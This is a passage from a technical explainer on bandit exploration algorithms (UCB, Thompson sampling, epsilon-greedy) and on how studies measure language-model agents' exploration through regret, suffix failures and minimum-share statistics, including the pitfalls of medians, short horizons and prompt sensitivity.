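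The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer and colleagues derived from an earlier policy by Agrawal (1995). Its bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played. After eight rounds the scores are 1.51 for red, 1.94 for blue and 2.04 for green, so UCB1 chooses green even though that arm has never produced a reward.

The two policies use the same data and the same idea, and differ only in the size of the bonus. If the formula has a constant C, the policy in this example chooses red when C is below about 0.15, blue when C is between 0.15 and 2.9, and green when C is larger. UCB1 uses 2 ln 8, or 4.2, in place of C.

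Auer and colleagues chose the bonus so that an arm's average is unlikely to miss its true mean by more than the bonus. For any given number of choices, the chance of a miss in one direction is at most 1/t⁴. UCB1 can choose an inferior arm only in one of three situations:

- the best arm's average lies below its mean by more than its bonus;
- the inferior arm's average lies above its mean by more than its bonus;
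- the inferior arm's bonus is still larger than half its gap.

The two kinds of miss are so rare that together they add less than five choices per arm over a run of any length. A bonus larger than half the gap is impossible once the agent has chosen the arm 8 ln T / Δ² times. Multiplying the number of choices by the gap and adding up over the inferior arms gives the guarantee

regret ≤ Σᵢ (8 ln T) / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σᵢ Δᵢ

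This bound holds for any number of rounds and any rewards between 0 and 1, and the policy needs no information about the gaps. But like the bound from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, it is far too loose to be informative over 100 rounds.

The growing logarithm keeps UCB1 from abandoning the best arm for good, as greedy can. A neglected arm's score rises slowly with t until the agent tries the arm again, whereas with a constant C the score does not change. Suppose the best arm on the standard instance gives a reward of 0 on each of its first seven tries. With C = 1 its score is then √(1/7), or 0.38, while the score of an inferior arm settles near its true mean of 0.40 after many rounds. The policy may never choose the best arm again. Under UCB1, the best arm's score would reach 1.15 by round 100 if the agent had not tried it again.

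Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with two arms, any policy whose scores stay within a constant-size bonus of the averages has a positive probability of failing, so its regret eventually grows linearly. That probability shrinks exponentially as the constant C that sets the bonus size increases, so a constant C can still work very well in a short test.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues and *DORA Explorer* both use C = 1. *DORA Explorer* cites UCB's theoretical guarantees as a reason to use it as a reference, but those guarantees apply to versions with a logarithm in the bonus. The simulated UCB loses the best arm in about 1% of its 500-round runs.

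### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling represents the agent's beliefs about each arm's mean reward as a probability distribution, given the rewards so far. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an arm therefore equals the probability, under the agent's current beliefs, that the arm is the best.

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, set out the standard version for rewards of 0 or 1:

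1. Start every arm with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which makes all means between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. For an arm that has paid 1 in S rounds and 0 in F rounds, use the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1). Its mean is (S + 1) / (S + F + 2), and it becomes narrower as the number of rounds grows.
3. Draw one value from each arm's distribution and choose the arm with the highest value.
4. Add the new reward to that arm's S or F, and repeat.

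When rewards can take other values between 0 and 1, Agrawal and Goyal randomly convert each reward to 0 or 1. A reward of 0.7, for example, counts as a success with probability 0.7.

In the three-arm example, red has Beta(4, 3), blue has Beta(2, 2) and green has Beta(1, 2). If the draws are 0.48, 0.61 and 0.22, the policy chooses blue. Over many repetitions of round nine, it would choose red 50% of the time, blue 35% and green 14%.

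| Policy | Red (3 of 5) | Blue (1 of 2) | Green (0 of 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Red |
| UCB, bonus √(1/n) | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.00 | Blue |
| UCB1, bonus √(2 ln 8 / n) | 1.51 | 1.94 | 2.04 | Green |
| Thompson sampling (chance of choosing the arm) | 50% | 35% | 14% | Any |

Thompson sampling also recovers from the bad start that traps greedy. If the best arm on the standard instance gives a reward of 0 on its first try, the distribution for its mean becomes Beta(1, 2), and a draw from that distribution exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.6², or 36%. Even if the other four arms were known to have a mean of 0.4, the policy would have a 36% chance of choosing the best arm in each round until new rewards changed the distribution.

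*On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (Thompson, 1933) introduced Thompson sampling, but a proof that the policy works well took almost eighty years. The proof is difficult because an agent that has rarely chosen the best arm has only vague beliefs about it, so an inferior arm can repeatedly get the highest sampled value. If the agent has never chosen the best arm and knows that an inferior arm's mean is 0.4, it chooses the inferior arm 40% of the time, no matter how often it has already done so. UCB1 would choose the best arm at once because of its bonus.

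Agrawal and Goyal were the first to prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows logarithmically. For two arms, their bound is of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³. For more arms, it is of order (Σ 1/Δᵢ²)² ln T, where the sum runs over the inferior arms. This bound grows much faster than the UCB1 bound as the gaps shrink. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that the policy is asymptotically optimal, meaning its regret approaches the Lai–Robbins bound over very long runs. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a bound of order √(KT ln T) that does not depend on the gaps.

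### What each policy stands for in a comparison

Greedy shows how an agent performs without exploration. The difference between greedy and a good exploring policy measures how much exploration helps on a given instance and horizon. In *DORA Explorer*, UCB leads greedy on the standard instance by 6.6 points at 200 rounds and 30.9 at 500. If the lead is small, even a perfect explorer can hardly score better than greedy, so the test reveals little about exploration.

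UCB uses directed exploration, because its bonus leads it to the arms it knows least about. Thompson sampling explores randomly, and the amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. The two can behave quite differently over a short run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that over 100 rounds on the standard instance, UCB chose the arm with the highest average so far in 76% of rounds, compared with 62% for Thompson sampling. By this measure, Thompson sampling explored more than UCB, and it also earned less.

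Epsilon-greedy is useful because ε can be adjusted. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it with a range of ε values to show the trade-off between two kinds of failure. A low ε makes the agent likely to abandon the best arm, and a high ε makes it spread its choices over all the arms without settling on one. An experimenter can then see whether a language model does better than this trade-off or falls somewhere along it.

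### How tuning decides the ranking

How these policies rank depends heavily on their settings. Auer and colleagues tested this on seven instances, three with two arms and four with ten, in runs of 100,000 rounds averaged over 100 repetitions. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε was almost always the best when they searched for the best c for each instance and supplied the true gap as d. Its performance fell quickly when c was wrong, and no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven. Even with the best c, it did worse on two of the ten-armed instances. It explores all arms equally, so it wastes many rounds when there are several bad arms, particularly if some are much worse than others.

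They also tried a version of UCB1 whose bonus depends on how much each arm's rewards vary and, for 0/1 rewards, is at most about a third of UCB1's. This version did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. In the three-arm example, the new policy would choose blue, with a score of 1.01 against 0.92 for red and 0.72 for green.

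A smaller bonus matters even more in the short runs that researchers use with language models. A rough calculation for the standard instance treats each arm's average as equal to its true mean. Over 100 rounds, UCB1 would choose the best arm about 32 times and each inferior arm about 17 times, for a regret of about 14. Random choice has a regret of 16. With a bonus of √(1/n), UCB would choose the best arm about 62 times, for a regret of about 7.5, though the regret in simulations is nearer 9 because the averages fluctuate. A language model with a regret of 11 would therefore beat UCB1, which has the stronger guarantee, but lose to the UCB that most studies use.

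Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not tune their reference policies. Using default settings avoids the bias that comes from tuning the references, but it favors the language model if the experimenter tries many prompts and reports the best. Choosing among 48 prompt and temperature configurations is tuning, just as choosing among 48 values of C would be. To give both sides the same opportunity, the experimenter can pick the settings on one set of instances and compare the agents on another, or report the references at several settings.

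### How priors decide the ranking

Thompson sampling has no bonus to tune, but it needs a prior, the distribution that represents the agent's beliefs before the first round. Beta(1, 1) is a natural choice when the agent has no information about the arms. On the standard instance this prior is very cautious, since it makes means of 0.05 or 0.95 as likely as 0.4 or 0.6.

Suppose an agent has chosen each of two arms 20 times, and one has given a reward 12 times and the other 8 times. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on each arm's mean, Thompson sampling has about a 10% chance of choosing the arm with 8 successes next. If the agent knew that one arm had a mean of 0.6 and the other 0.4, but not which was which, the chance would be only about 4%. Each success would then multiply the odds that an arm is the better one by 1.5, and each failure would divide them by 1.5, so the odds in favour of the arm with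 12 successes would be 1.5⁸ to 1, or about 26 to 1. This knowledge lowers regret even though the algorithm and the rewards are the same. A language model trained on similar instances has the same kind of advantage.

### Thompson sampling with a language model inside

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, compared Thompson sampling with a version of the same algorithm in which a language model carries out the steps. Their starting point was posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps and reduces to ordinary Thompson sampling in a bandit problem. They split each round among three calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o:

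1. One call reads a written description of the agent's current beliefs and writes down a plausible mean for each arm.
2. Another call chooses the arm that would be best if those means were true.
3. The last call reads the reward and updates the description of the beliefs.

The agent began with a Beta(1, 1) prior for each arm, stated in words. This was enough for the model to count each arm's successes and failures. The model also had little trouble with the second step and nearly always chose the arm with the highest written mean.

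The weak point was the random draw. Arumugam and Griffiths tested the agent on the standard instance for 100 rounds, with four temperatures for the call that writes down the means. At temperatures up to 1, the model often wrote down means that favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent behaved much like greedy. At a temperature of 1, its regret over 100 rounds was still tolerable, but they expected it to grow linearly in a longer run. At temperatures above 1, the agent explored more and behaved more like real Thompson sampling, and at 1.2 it had lower regret than Thompson sampling.

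This is weak evidence that the language model version is better. It won in only one of four settings, and each setting had only 20 runs, against 1,000 for Thompson sampling. If the regret of single runs has a standard deviation of around 4 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 20, a 20-run average has a standard error of about 0.9. The best of four equally good settings would then look about 0.9 points better than it really is, by chance. A horizon of 100 rounds also favours agents that explore less than Thompson sampling with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which would still do much of its exploring after that. The experiment does show that a language model can run the algorithm reasonably well if something outside it, here the temperature, supplies enough randomness.

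A further experiment shows the effect of the prior more clearly. An agent had 20 rounds to solve a customer's technical problem, and in each round it could ask a question or propose a solution. GPT-4o wrote the prior, a list of possible causes with a probability for each. When GPT-4o wrote the list unaided, the true cause was sometimes missing, and the agent performed about as well as other language model agents. Arumugam and Griffiths then gave GPT-4o the true solution as one possibility and let it assign the probability, and the agent did far better than the others. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a prior certain to include the right answer.

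### Whether UCB and Thompson sampling are an upper bound

*DORA Explorer* treats UCB and Thompson sampling as "upper-bound references" instead of baselines, meaning that a language model can at best come close to their performance. It does so because the algorithms have theoretical guarantees and act directly on the arms, whereas a language model has to express each choice in words and may produce an invalid answer.

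The paper's own method makes a language model explore without retraining it. In the bandit version, the program asks the model for a list of candidate actions and scores each one by how much probability the model gives to its wording, with a penalty if that probability is uneven from token to token. It then draws one candidate at random, and a setting called λ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at λ = 40, the final value, the draw nearly always picks the top candidate. λ rises slowly at first, to about 3 halfway through the run and about 15 after four fifths of it, so the agent explores early and exploits late.

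The following results are for the standard instance, with 1,000 runs for each algorithm and 20 for each language model agent.

| Agent | Regret, 200 rounds | Regret, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, bonus √(1/n) | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 17.6 | 25.7 |
| Greedy | 20.3 | 48.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 22.4 | 45.0 |
| DORA with Llama-3.1 8B | 15.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B alone, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 90.0 |

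At 200 rounds, DORA has lower regret than Thompson sampling, one of its two upper bounds on performance. With another model, Qwen-2.5 7B, DORA's regret is even lower, at 14.7. At 500 rounds, Thompson sampling has lower regret than DORA, which *DORA Explorer* attributes to Thompson sampling's guarantee becoming stronger with more samples. UCB leads at both horizons and on a harder instance with nine arms.

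The comparison at 200 rounds also depends on tuning. *DORA Explorer* reports results for six weights of the unevenness penalty on the standard instance, with regret ranging from 15.3 to 19.3. Three of the six beat Thompson sampling. Changing how fast λ increases lowers regret to 13.8, almost the same as UCB's, but one run in 20 then lost the best arm, and the paper prefers the safer value. DORA's schedule for λ also uses the horizon, so the agent can stop exploring as the end approaches. UCB and Thompson sampling do not use the horizon, and they ran with default settings.

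The proof that Thompson sampling is optimal applies only to very long runs. In a test of a few hundred rounds on one particular instance, an agent can beat both UCB and Thompson sampling by exploring less, knowing the horizon, having a more accurate prior, or guessing the best arm from its name. An agent that beats UCB may have done any of these.

A true upper bound on performance exists only relative to a distribution of instances. If the experimenter draws the instances from a known distribution, no agent without extra information can have a lower average regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for that distribution and horizon. Arumugam and Griffiths computed this policy for a game in which the agent has eight attempts to find the correct lock combination among 720, and plotted its regret beside the language models'.

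For bandit problems, the calculation is feasible only when there are few arms, because it has to consider every combination of successes and failures that the agent could have seen. Over 100 rounds, there are about 4.6 million combinations with two arms, which an ordinary computer can handle, and about 47 trillion with five.

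## Exploration failures that short experiments miss

Over 100 rounds, an agent can earn about as much as Thompson sampling and still permanently stop choosing the best arm in half of its runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found this in 2024 when they tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still in use. Arumugam and Griffiths adopted the study's five-armed bandit instance, and *DORA Explorer* adopted both the instance and the practice of counting failed runs.

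The main experiment ran each agent on the standard instance for 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs with each configuration, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played 10, and each reference policy played 1,000. The basic configuration describes the buttons in neutral wording, lists every past round, asks for one colour with no reasoning, and uses temperature 0. Other configurations added an advertising story or a hint about exploring, because these might help a model draw on material about bandit algorithms in its training data. GPT-4 often skipped the step-by-step reasoning when the instruction came only at the start, so one version of its prompt repeated the instruction at the end.

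### Counting failed runs

Because reward was too noisy over so few runs, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted runs in which exploration had broken down. For suffix failures, they score each run r as

SuffFail(t, r) = 1 if the agent never chooses the best arm in rounds t to T, and 0 otherwise

and average over the R runs of a configuration:

SuffFailFreq(t) = (1/R) Σᵣ SuffFail(t, r)

A suffix failure is a run in which the agent never chooses the best arm after round t, usually set to T/2, where T is the total number of rounds. In a 100-round test, the suffix failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent ignores the best arm for the whole second half. An agent that has stopped choosing an arm gets no new evidence about it, so more rounds of the same play will not correct the mistake. Random choice almost never produces a suffix failure, because it would have to miss the best arm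 about 50 times in a row, which happens roughly once in 70,000 runs.

Random choice is still a poor strategy, and the second statistic detects agents that resemble it. It takes the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm:

MinFrac(T) = (1/R) Σᵣ minᵢ Nᵢ(r) / T

where Nᵢ(r) is the number of rounds in run r in which the agent chose arm i. Multiplying by K, the number of arms, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent chooses the five arms 70, 12, 8, 6 and 4 times, the smallest share is 4% and the scaled value is 0.20. Random choice scores about 0.74 over 100 rounds and not 1, because by chance the least-chosen arm gets about 15 rounds instead of 20.

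Krishnamurthy and colleagues diagnose a uniform-like failure when the scaled value stays well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling and does not fall during the run. They set no numerical threshold for this diagnosis.

The table gives their results for GPT-4 on the standard instance. In greedy rounds, the agent chose the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Agent, 100 rounds | Median rescaled reward | Suffix failures | Scaled minimum share | Greedy rounds |
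|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Basic, answers with a distribution | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic, with summarised history | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
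| Basic, with exploration hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% |
| The same, answers with a distribution | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, instruction repeated | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than all three reference policies, earning 52.5 points against about 49.5 for Thompson sampling and 51 for UCB. But in five of its ten runs, it never chose the best arm in the second half. Its scaled minimum share was 0.03. An agent that tries its least-chosen arm exactly once scores 0.05, as greedy did, so GPT-4 must have left at least one arm untried in several runs.

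Only the prompt in the last row avoided both kinds of failure. Four other GPT-4 configurations scored higher on reward, but all four had suffix failures in at least 30% of their runs. The study tested 50 configurations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this instance with the buttons story, and 45 of them had suffix failures in at least 15% of runs. Four of the remaining five spread their choices too evenly. One GPT-3.5 configuration had a scaled minimum share of 0.66, close to that of random choice.

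### What a median does to good and bad runs

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 found the best arm early and stayed with it in some runs, but chose it only a handful of times in others. When runs fall into two groups, few of them may be close to the median.

An agent might always choose the best arm in some runs and never choose it in the others. On the standard instance, its good runs earn about 60 points and its bad runs about 40, each give or take 5. With ten runs, its median rescaled reward will be about 0.5 if five are good, 0.77 if six are good, and 0.23 if four are good. One good run more or less than five therefore moves the median by 0.27, more than the 0.15 gap between greedy and UCB in the table.

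The median also favours an agent that fails in slightly less than half of its runs, because the middle run is then a success. At 200 rounds, greedy had a median rescaled reward of 0.60 and Thompson sampling had 0.59, although greedy's suffix failure rate was 47% and Thompson sampling's was 0%. Each figure came from 1,000 runs, so chance does not explain the tie. Greedy does worse on the mean, which counts the bad runs in full. The simulations in *DORA Explorer* give mean regrets of 20.3 for greedy and 17.6 for Thompson sampling at this horizon, which correspond to mean rescaled rewards of 0.49 and 0.56.

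Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran their successful prompt for 200 rounds, this time with 40 runs. It had the fewest failures but also the lowest median reward, 0.54, compared with 0.60 for greedy and 0.65 for a version of the prompt that used the raw history instead of the summary. In that version, 12% of runs ended in suffix failure.

The mean is better than the median here because it fully counts failed runs, but it can also be misleading in short experiments.

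### How many rounds and how many runs

For example, if half of the all-or-nothing agent's runs are perfect and half never pull the best arm, its mean regret after 100 rounds is (0 + 20)/2 = 10. Thompson sampling's median reward of 0.47 corresponds to a regret of about 10.6, so the two agents look about equally good. After 1,000 rounds, the all-or-nothing agent has a mean regret of 100, while Thompson sampling would have about 32 if its regret kept growing at the logarithmic rate it shows between 200 and 500 rounds.

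More runs would not help distinguish the two agents at 100 rounds, because their expected regret is nearly the same. The table shows how many runs are needed at each horizon for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The Thompson sampling figures at 200 and 500 rounds come from the *DORA Explorer* simulations.

| Rounds | All-or-nothing agent, mean regret | Thompson sampling, mean regret | Runs needed | Model calls |
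|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 10.6 | no number is enough | – |
| 200 | 20 | 17.6 | about 540 | about 109,000 |
| 500 | 50 | 25.7 | about 33 | about 17,000 |

Counting suffix failures requires far fewer calls. Five runs of 100 rounds take 500 calls, and if half of an agent's runs fail, the five will include at least one failure 97% of the time. Thompson sampling, with a failure rate of 1%, would produce at least one failure in five runs only about 5% of the time.

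Reward comparisons can easily miss a difference between agents even when their expected scores differ. UCB's median lead over greedy at 100 rounds is 0.15 on the rescaled measure, or 0.03 in average reward. Random payouts alone give the average reward of a 100-round run a standard deviation of about 0.049, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.016. The lead of 0.03 is less than two standard errors. The error is larger for agents whose runs split into good and bad ones, such as the all-or-nothing agent. Its average reward has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so ten runs leave a standard error of 0.035, and detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 100 runs.

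Calculating regret from the arms' true means removes the randomness of the payouts, but this helps some agents much more than others. If a steady agent's regret has a standard deviation of about 3 points across runs, payout noise of about 4.9 points raises the standard deviation of its total reward to about 5.7. Using regret instead of reward then cuts the number of runs needed by almost three quarters. For the all-or-nothing agent, the standard deviation falls only from 11.1 points to 10, which saves about a fifth of the runs. Most of its variation comes from whether it finds the best arm, and regret still includes that variation.

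Failure rates have sampling error too. Five failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. That range is wide, but it excludes UCB's rate of 2%, which would produce five or more failures in ten runs less than once in a million tests. Zero failures in ten runs is much weaker evidence, because an agent that fails 20% of the time will show none about 11% of the time. Among 50 configurations, a few might pass this way.

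This is why the second test of the successful GPT-4 prompt matters. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had one suffix failure (3%), while the raw-history version had five. Five failures are too many for an agent as reliable as UCB, so there is good evidence that GPT-4 failed with the raw history. The evidence that the summary caused the improvement is weaker, because two prompts with the same true failure rate would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

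### Whether an early failure lasts

Suffix failures matter mainly because they are supposed to predict losses in longer runs. Greedy provides the clearest confirmation, with a suffix failure rate of 48% at 100 rounds and 47% at 200 in the 2024 study, and 46.5% at 500 in *DORA Explorer*. Nearly all the Greedy runs that fail have already failed by round 50, and they do not recover.

GPT-4 behaved similarly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each, and more than 60% of the runs ended in suffix failure. At this length the loss also showed up in reward, with GPT-4 earning substantially less than UCB and Thompson sampling. GPT-4 failed at least as often as in the short test, even though the prompt stated that there were 500 rounds. This suggests that the short test's failures were not simply a response to the small number of rounds stated in its prompt.

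Llama-3.1 8B, the small open model in *DORA Explorer*, is an extreme case. At temperature 0, it had a suffix failure rate of 90% over 500 rounds and chose the best arm in 10% of rounds. Both figures would result if it chose the best arm in every round of two of its 20 runs and never in the other 18. Its regret grew by 0.18 points per round over both 200 and 500 rounds.

A low suffix failure rate does not guarantee good play. At temperature 1.5, Llama-3.1 8B had no suffix failures in 20 runs because the sampling kept it moving between arms, but its regret was 34.6, about twice UCB's. In the 2024 study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw the same problem with GPT-4 prompts that asked for a distribution over arms. They ran two of these prompts for 200 rounds with 20 runs each. Neither produced suffix failures, but both earned clearly less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling, and their scaled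 minimum share did not fall over time the way it did for the reference policies.

The statistic can also raise false alarms. An agent that planned to retest every arm at round 150 would count as failing in a 100-round test if it had abandoned the best arm early, although it might recover soon afterwards. The reward lost to a failure also depends on the gap. On the standard instance, every failed run loses 0.2 points per round, but if the best two arms differ by only 0.01, settling on the second-best loses one point in 100 rounds. Experimenters who draw a new instance for each run should therefore report the gap in the failed runs along with the failure rate.

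Even a perfect policy would sometimes abandon the best arm, because near the end of a run another test would lose more reward than it could gain. This rarely needs to happen on the standard instance, where UCB's rate is 2%.

### Judging one round at a time

Full runs are expensive, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried a cheaper test. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds each, showed each one to an agent and asked for a single choice. They counted how often the agent chose the arm with the highest average reward and how often it chose the least-tried arm. An agent would be too greedy if it chose the arm with the highest average too often, and too close to random if it did so too rarely.

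The results depended heavily on which policy had generated the histories. UCB chose the arm with the highest average in 84% of histories generated by random choice, 66% of those generated by UCB itself and 55% of those generated by Thompson sampling. It chose the least-tried arm in 46% of the random histories but only 9% of its own.

UCB's exploration bonus explains much of this. After 30 random rounds, each arm has been tried about six times, so the bonuses are similar and the averages usually decide the choice. When UCB has made the earlier choices itself, the arms with high averages have also been tried many times and have small bonuses. The policy keeps the total scores (average plus bonus) nearly level, so a small difference can change which arm it picks next.

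GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt plus reasoning chose the arm with the highest average reward in 50%, 84% and 58% of cases across the three sets of histories, close to the range of UCB and Thompson sampling. In full runs, the same configuration had a suffix failure rate of 80%. The test could not detect this failure because none of the three sources produces histories like those the model creates in its own runs. For example, an agent that fixes on one arm in round three will, after 30 rounds, have tried that arm at least 28 times and the others hardly at all.

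The share of greedy rounds over a full run is a little more informative but still inconclusive. GPT-4 with the basic prompt chose the highest-average arm in only 52% of rounds, less often than UCB or Thompson sampling, but it was not exploring in the other rounds. Traces of individual runs show that it stuck with one arm for many rounds at a time, even when another arm had a better average. This behavior can miss the best arm just as easily as greedy play can.

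### Why easy instances flatter models

On the easier instance, with four arms and means of 0.75 and 0.25, GPT-4 looked much better. None of its nine configurations had a suffix failure, and seven had a median rescaled reward of 0.90 or more, against 0.88 for UCB and 0.84 for Thompson sampling. But greedy, which never explores, scored 0.92, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence of exploration.

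Greedy's result on this instance shows the same problem with medians. Greedy had suffix failures in 19% of its 1,000 runs. Most of these failures begin early, and each adds close to 50 points of regret to its run, so the failed runs alone add about 9 points to Greedy's mean regret. UCB's median reward corresponds to a regret of only about 6.

Each GPT-4 configuration had only three runs on this instance, and greedy would complete three runs without a failure more than half the time. The nine configurations together are stronger evidence, because greedy would be very unlikely to complete 27 runs without a failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that very little exploration is enough when the gap is large, and they warn against taking this result as evidence that GPT-4 explores as much as harder instances require. Even on this easier instance, GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt stopped choosing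 the best arm in 55% of its 20 runs.

Other studies show the same dependence on the gap. Wu and colleagues (2024), discussed by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, found that GPT-4 quickly settled on the better of two arms when the gap was 0.6, using a prompt much like the basic one. When Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) varied the gap between two arms in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling at gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 but struggled at 0.2.

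Wang and colleagues found that models can also score well because their usual first choice happens to be the better one. The models they tested chose between two planets that paid out with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek chose the better planet in 95% to 98% of rounds. They almost always started with Planet X, which was the better one, and then rarely tried the other. After a round without a reward, Gemini-2.5 switched planets 1% of the time and DeepSeek 2%.

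In a second condition, both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25. The models' total rewards were close to chance, but in 90% to 97% of runs at temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100. Sticking with one of two equal arms does not reduce the expected reward, but a model that does this when one arm is slightly better will often stick with the wrong one.

A short horizon, like a large gap, can hide a failure to explore. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than greedy on a two-armed task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that the runs were too short for UCB to do better than greedy, so the comparison could not show whether the model explored.

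### Small changes to the prompt

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten runs. Adding reasoning on its own left the number at five, summarising the history on its own raised it to six, and adding a hint about exploring on its own raised it to seven. Chance could produce differences this small in ten runs. The three changes together brought the number down to three, and repeating the instruction to reason at the end of the prompt brought it to zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that the changes interact, and that it is hard to say which of them help.

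A prompt that works for one model may also fail with another. GPT-4's successful prompt was based on a combination of hint, summary and reasoning. With GPT-3.5, the same combination led to suffix failures in 85% of runs, and the model chose the arm with the highest average in every round, as a greedy policy does. Temperature also affected the two models differently. With the basic prompt, raising it from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-4's failures only from five runs to four. For GPT-3.5, the same change eliminated suffix failures, but the scaled minimum share rose from 0.16 to 0.41 and the median reward stayed at 0.22, about what random choice earns.

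The advertising story was meant to check these findings, but it is a weak test. GPT-4 had three runs per configuration, and the successful prompt was not among the nine tested. For GPT-3.5, all eight prompts that asked for a distribution over advertisements have the same median reward (0.15), suffix failure rate (70%) and scaled minimum share (0) to two decimal places. Such close agreement is unlikely unless the program chose the same arms each time, which could be due to the model or a fault in the program that read its answers.

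Sasso and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits with three and five arms and randomly drawn means, using two prompts that differed in one phrase. One told the model to maximise reward by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success", and the other by "finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". The second wording gave significantly lower regret, while models given the first often committed early to an inferior arm.

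*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that the models' patterns of choice stayed qualitatively the same when the researchers varied the temperature, rescaled the rewards, moved the task into economic and medical settings, and gave the models roles with different ages, genders and attitudes to risk. This is compatible with the 2024 study because these checks changed the story and the scale of the rewards, whereas the largest effects in 2024 came from how the model received its history, whether it reasoned and how it gave its answer. A pattern can also stay qualitatively the same while the failure rate rises from 30% to 50%.

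### Tests of newer models

Tests of later models suggest that some causes of failure are gone. Harris and Slivkins, two of the 2024 researchers, returned to the question in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) with models up to GPT-5.2. They gave each model a raw history of rewards for five arms and asked it to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes as the history grew longer and the averages got closer, but GPT-5-mini was right every time.

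Harris and Slivkins regard this as a partial explanation of the 2024 failures, since a model that cannot tell which arm is ahead will not exploit reliably. But a model that only exploits behaves like the greedy policy, which can also fail. In 2024, GPT-4 with the summarised history chose the arm with the highest average reward in 99% of rounds and had suffix failures in six of ten runs.

According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) got better results on the standard instance with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The prompt asked for reasoning and a distribution over arms, and it gave the history in importance-weighted form, dividing each observed loss by the agent's probability of choosing that arm. Over 100 rounds, both models earned high rewards with no suffix failures and a low minimum share. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly and GPT-4o began to abandon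 the best arm. As with the summarised history, success depended on a calculation that the program did for the model.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B on a task in which the model repeatedly passes arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. Each prompt showed how often the model had used each agent and how well that agent had done. In most of the 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models chose the better agent either close to 0 times or close to 50 times. UCB's counts were concentrated towards the higher end.

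Regret would hardly have revealed this. The largest possible regret is 5 points, and an agent that commits to the right partner in half its runs and the wrong one in the rest has a mean regret of 2.5, the same as random choice. The task is also too short to identify the better partner reliably. After 25 questions each, the worse one would still be ahead about a quarter of the time. An agent will therefore sometimes commit to the wrong partner in 50 rounds, but it can avoid committing within the first few.

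Reasoning appears to help models explore. Zhang and colleagues found that models with reasoning explored in a more directed way than those without, and reached human levels of exploration when the arms' means were fixed. Karim and Keon tested models from 2025 and 2026, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Their laboratory task scores the quality of the final pick and divides the shortfall into exploration loss and selection loss. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, had an exploration loss of 0.93 and a selection loss of 0.16, and DeepSeek V3.1 had 0.94 and 0.06. Training models on bandit problems may also help, although Chen and colleagues found that it made suffix failures more frequent.

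## Lower average regret with more failed runs

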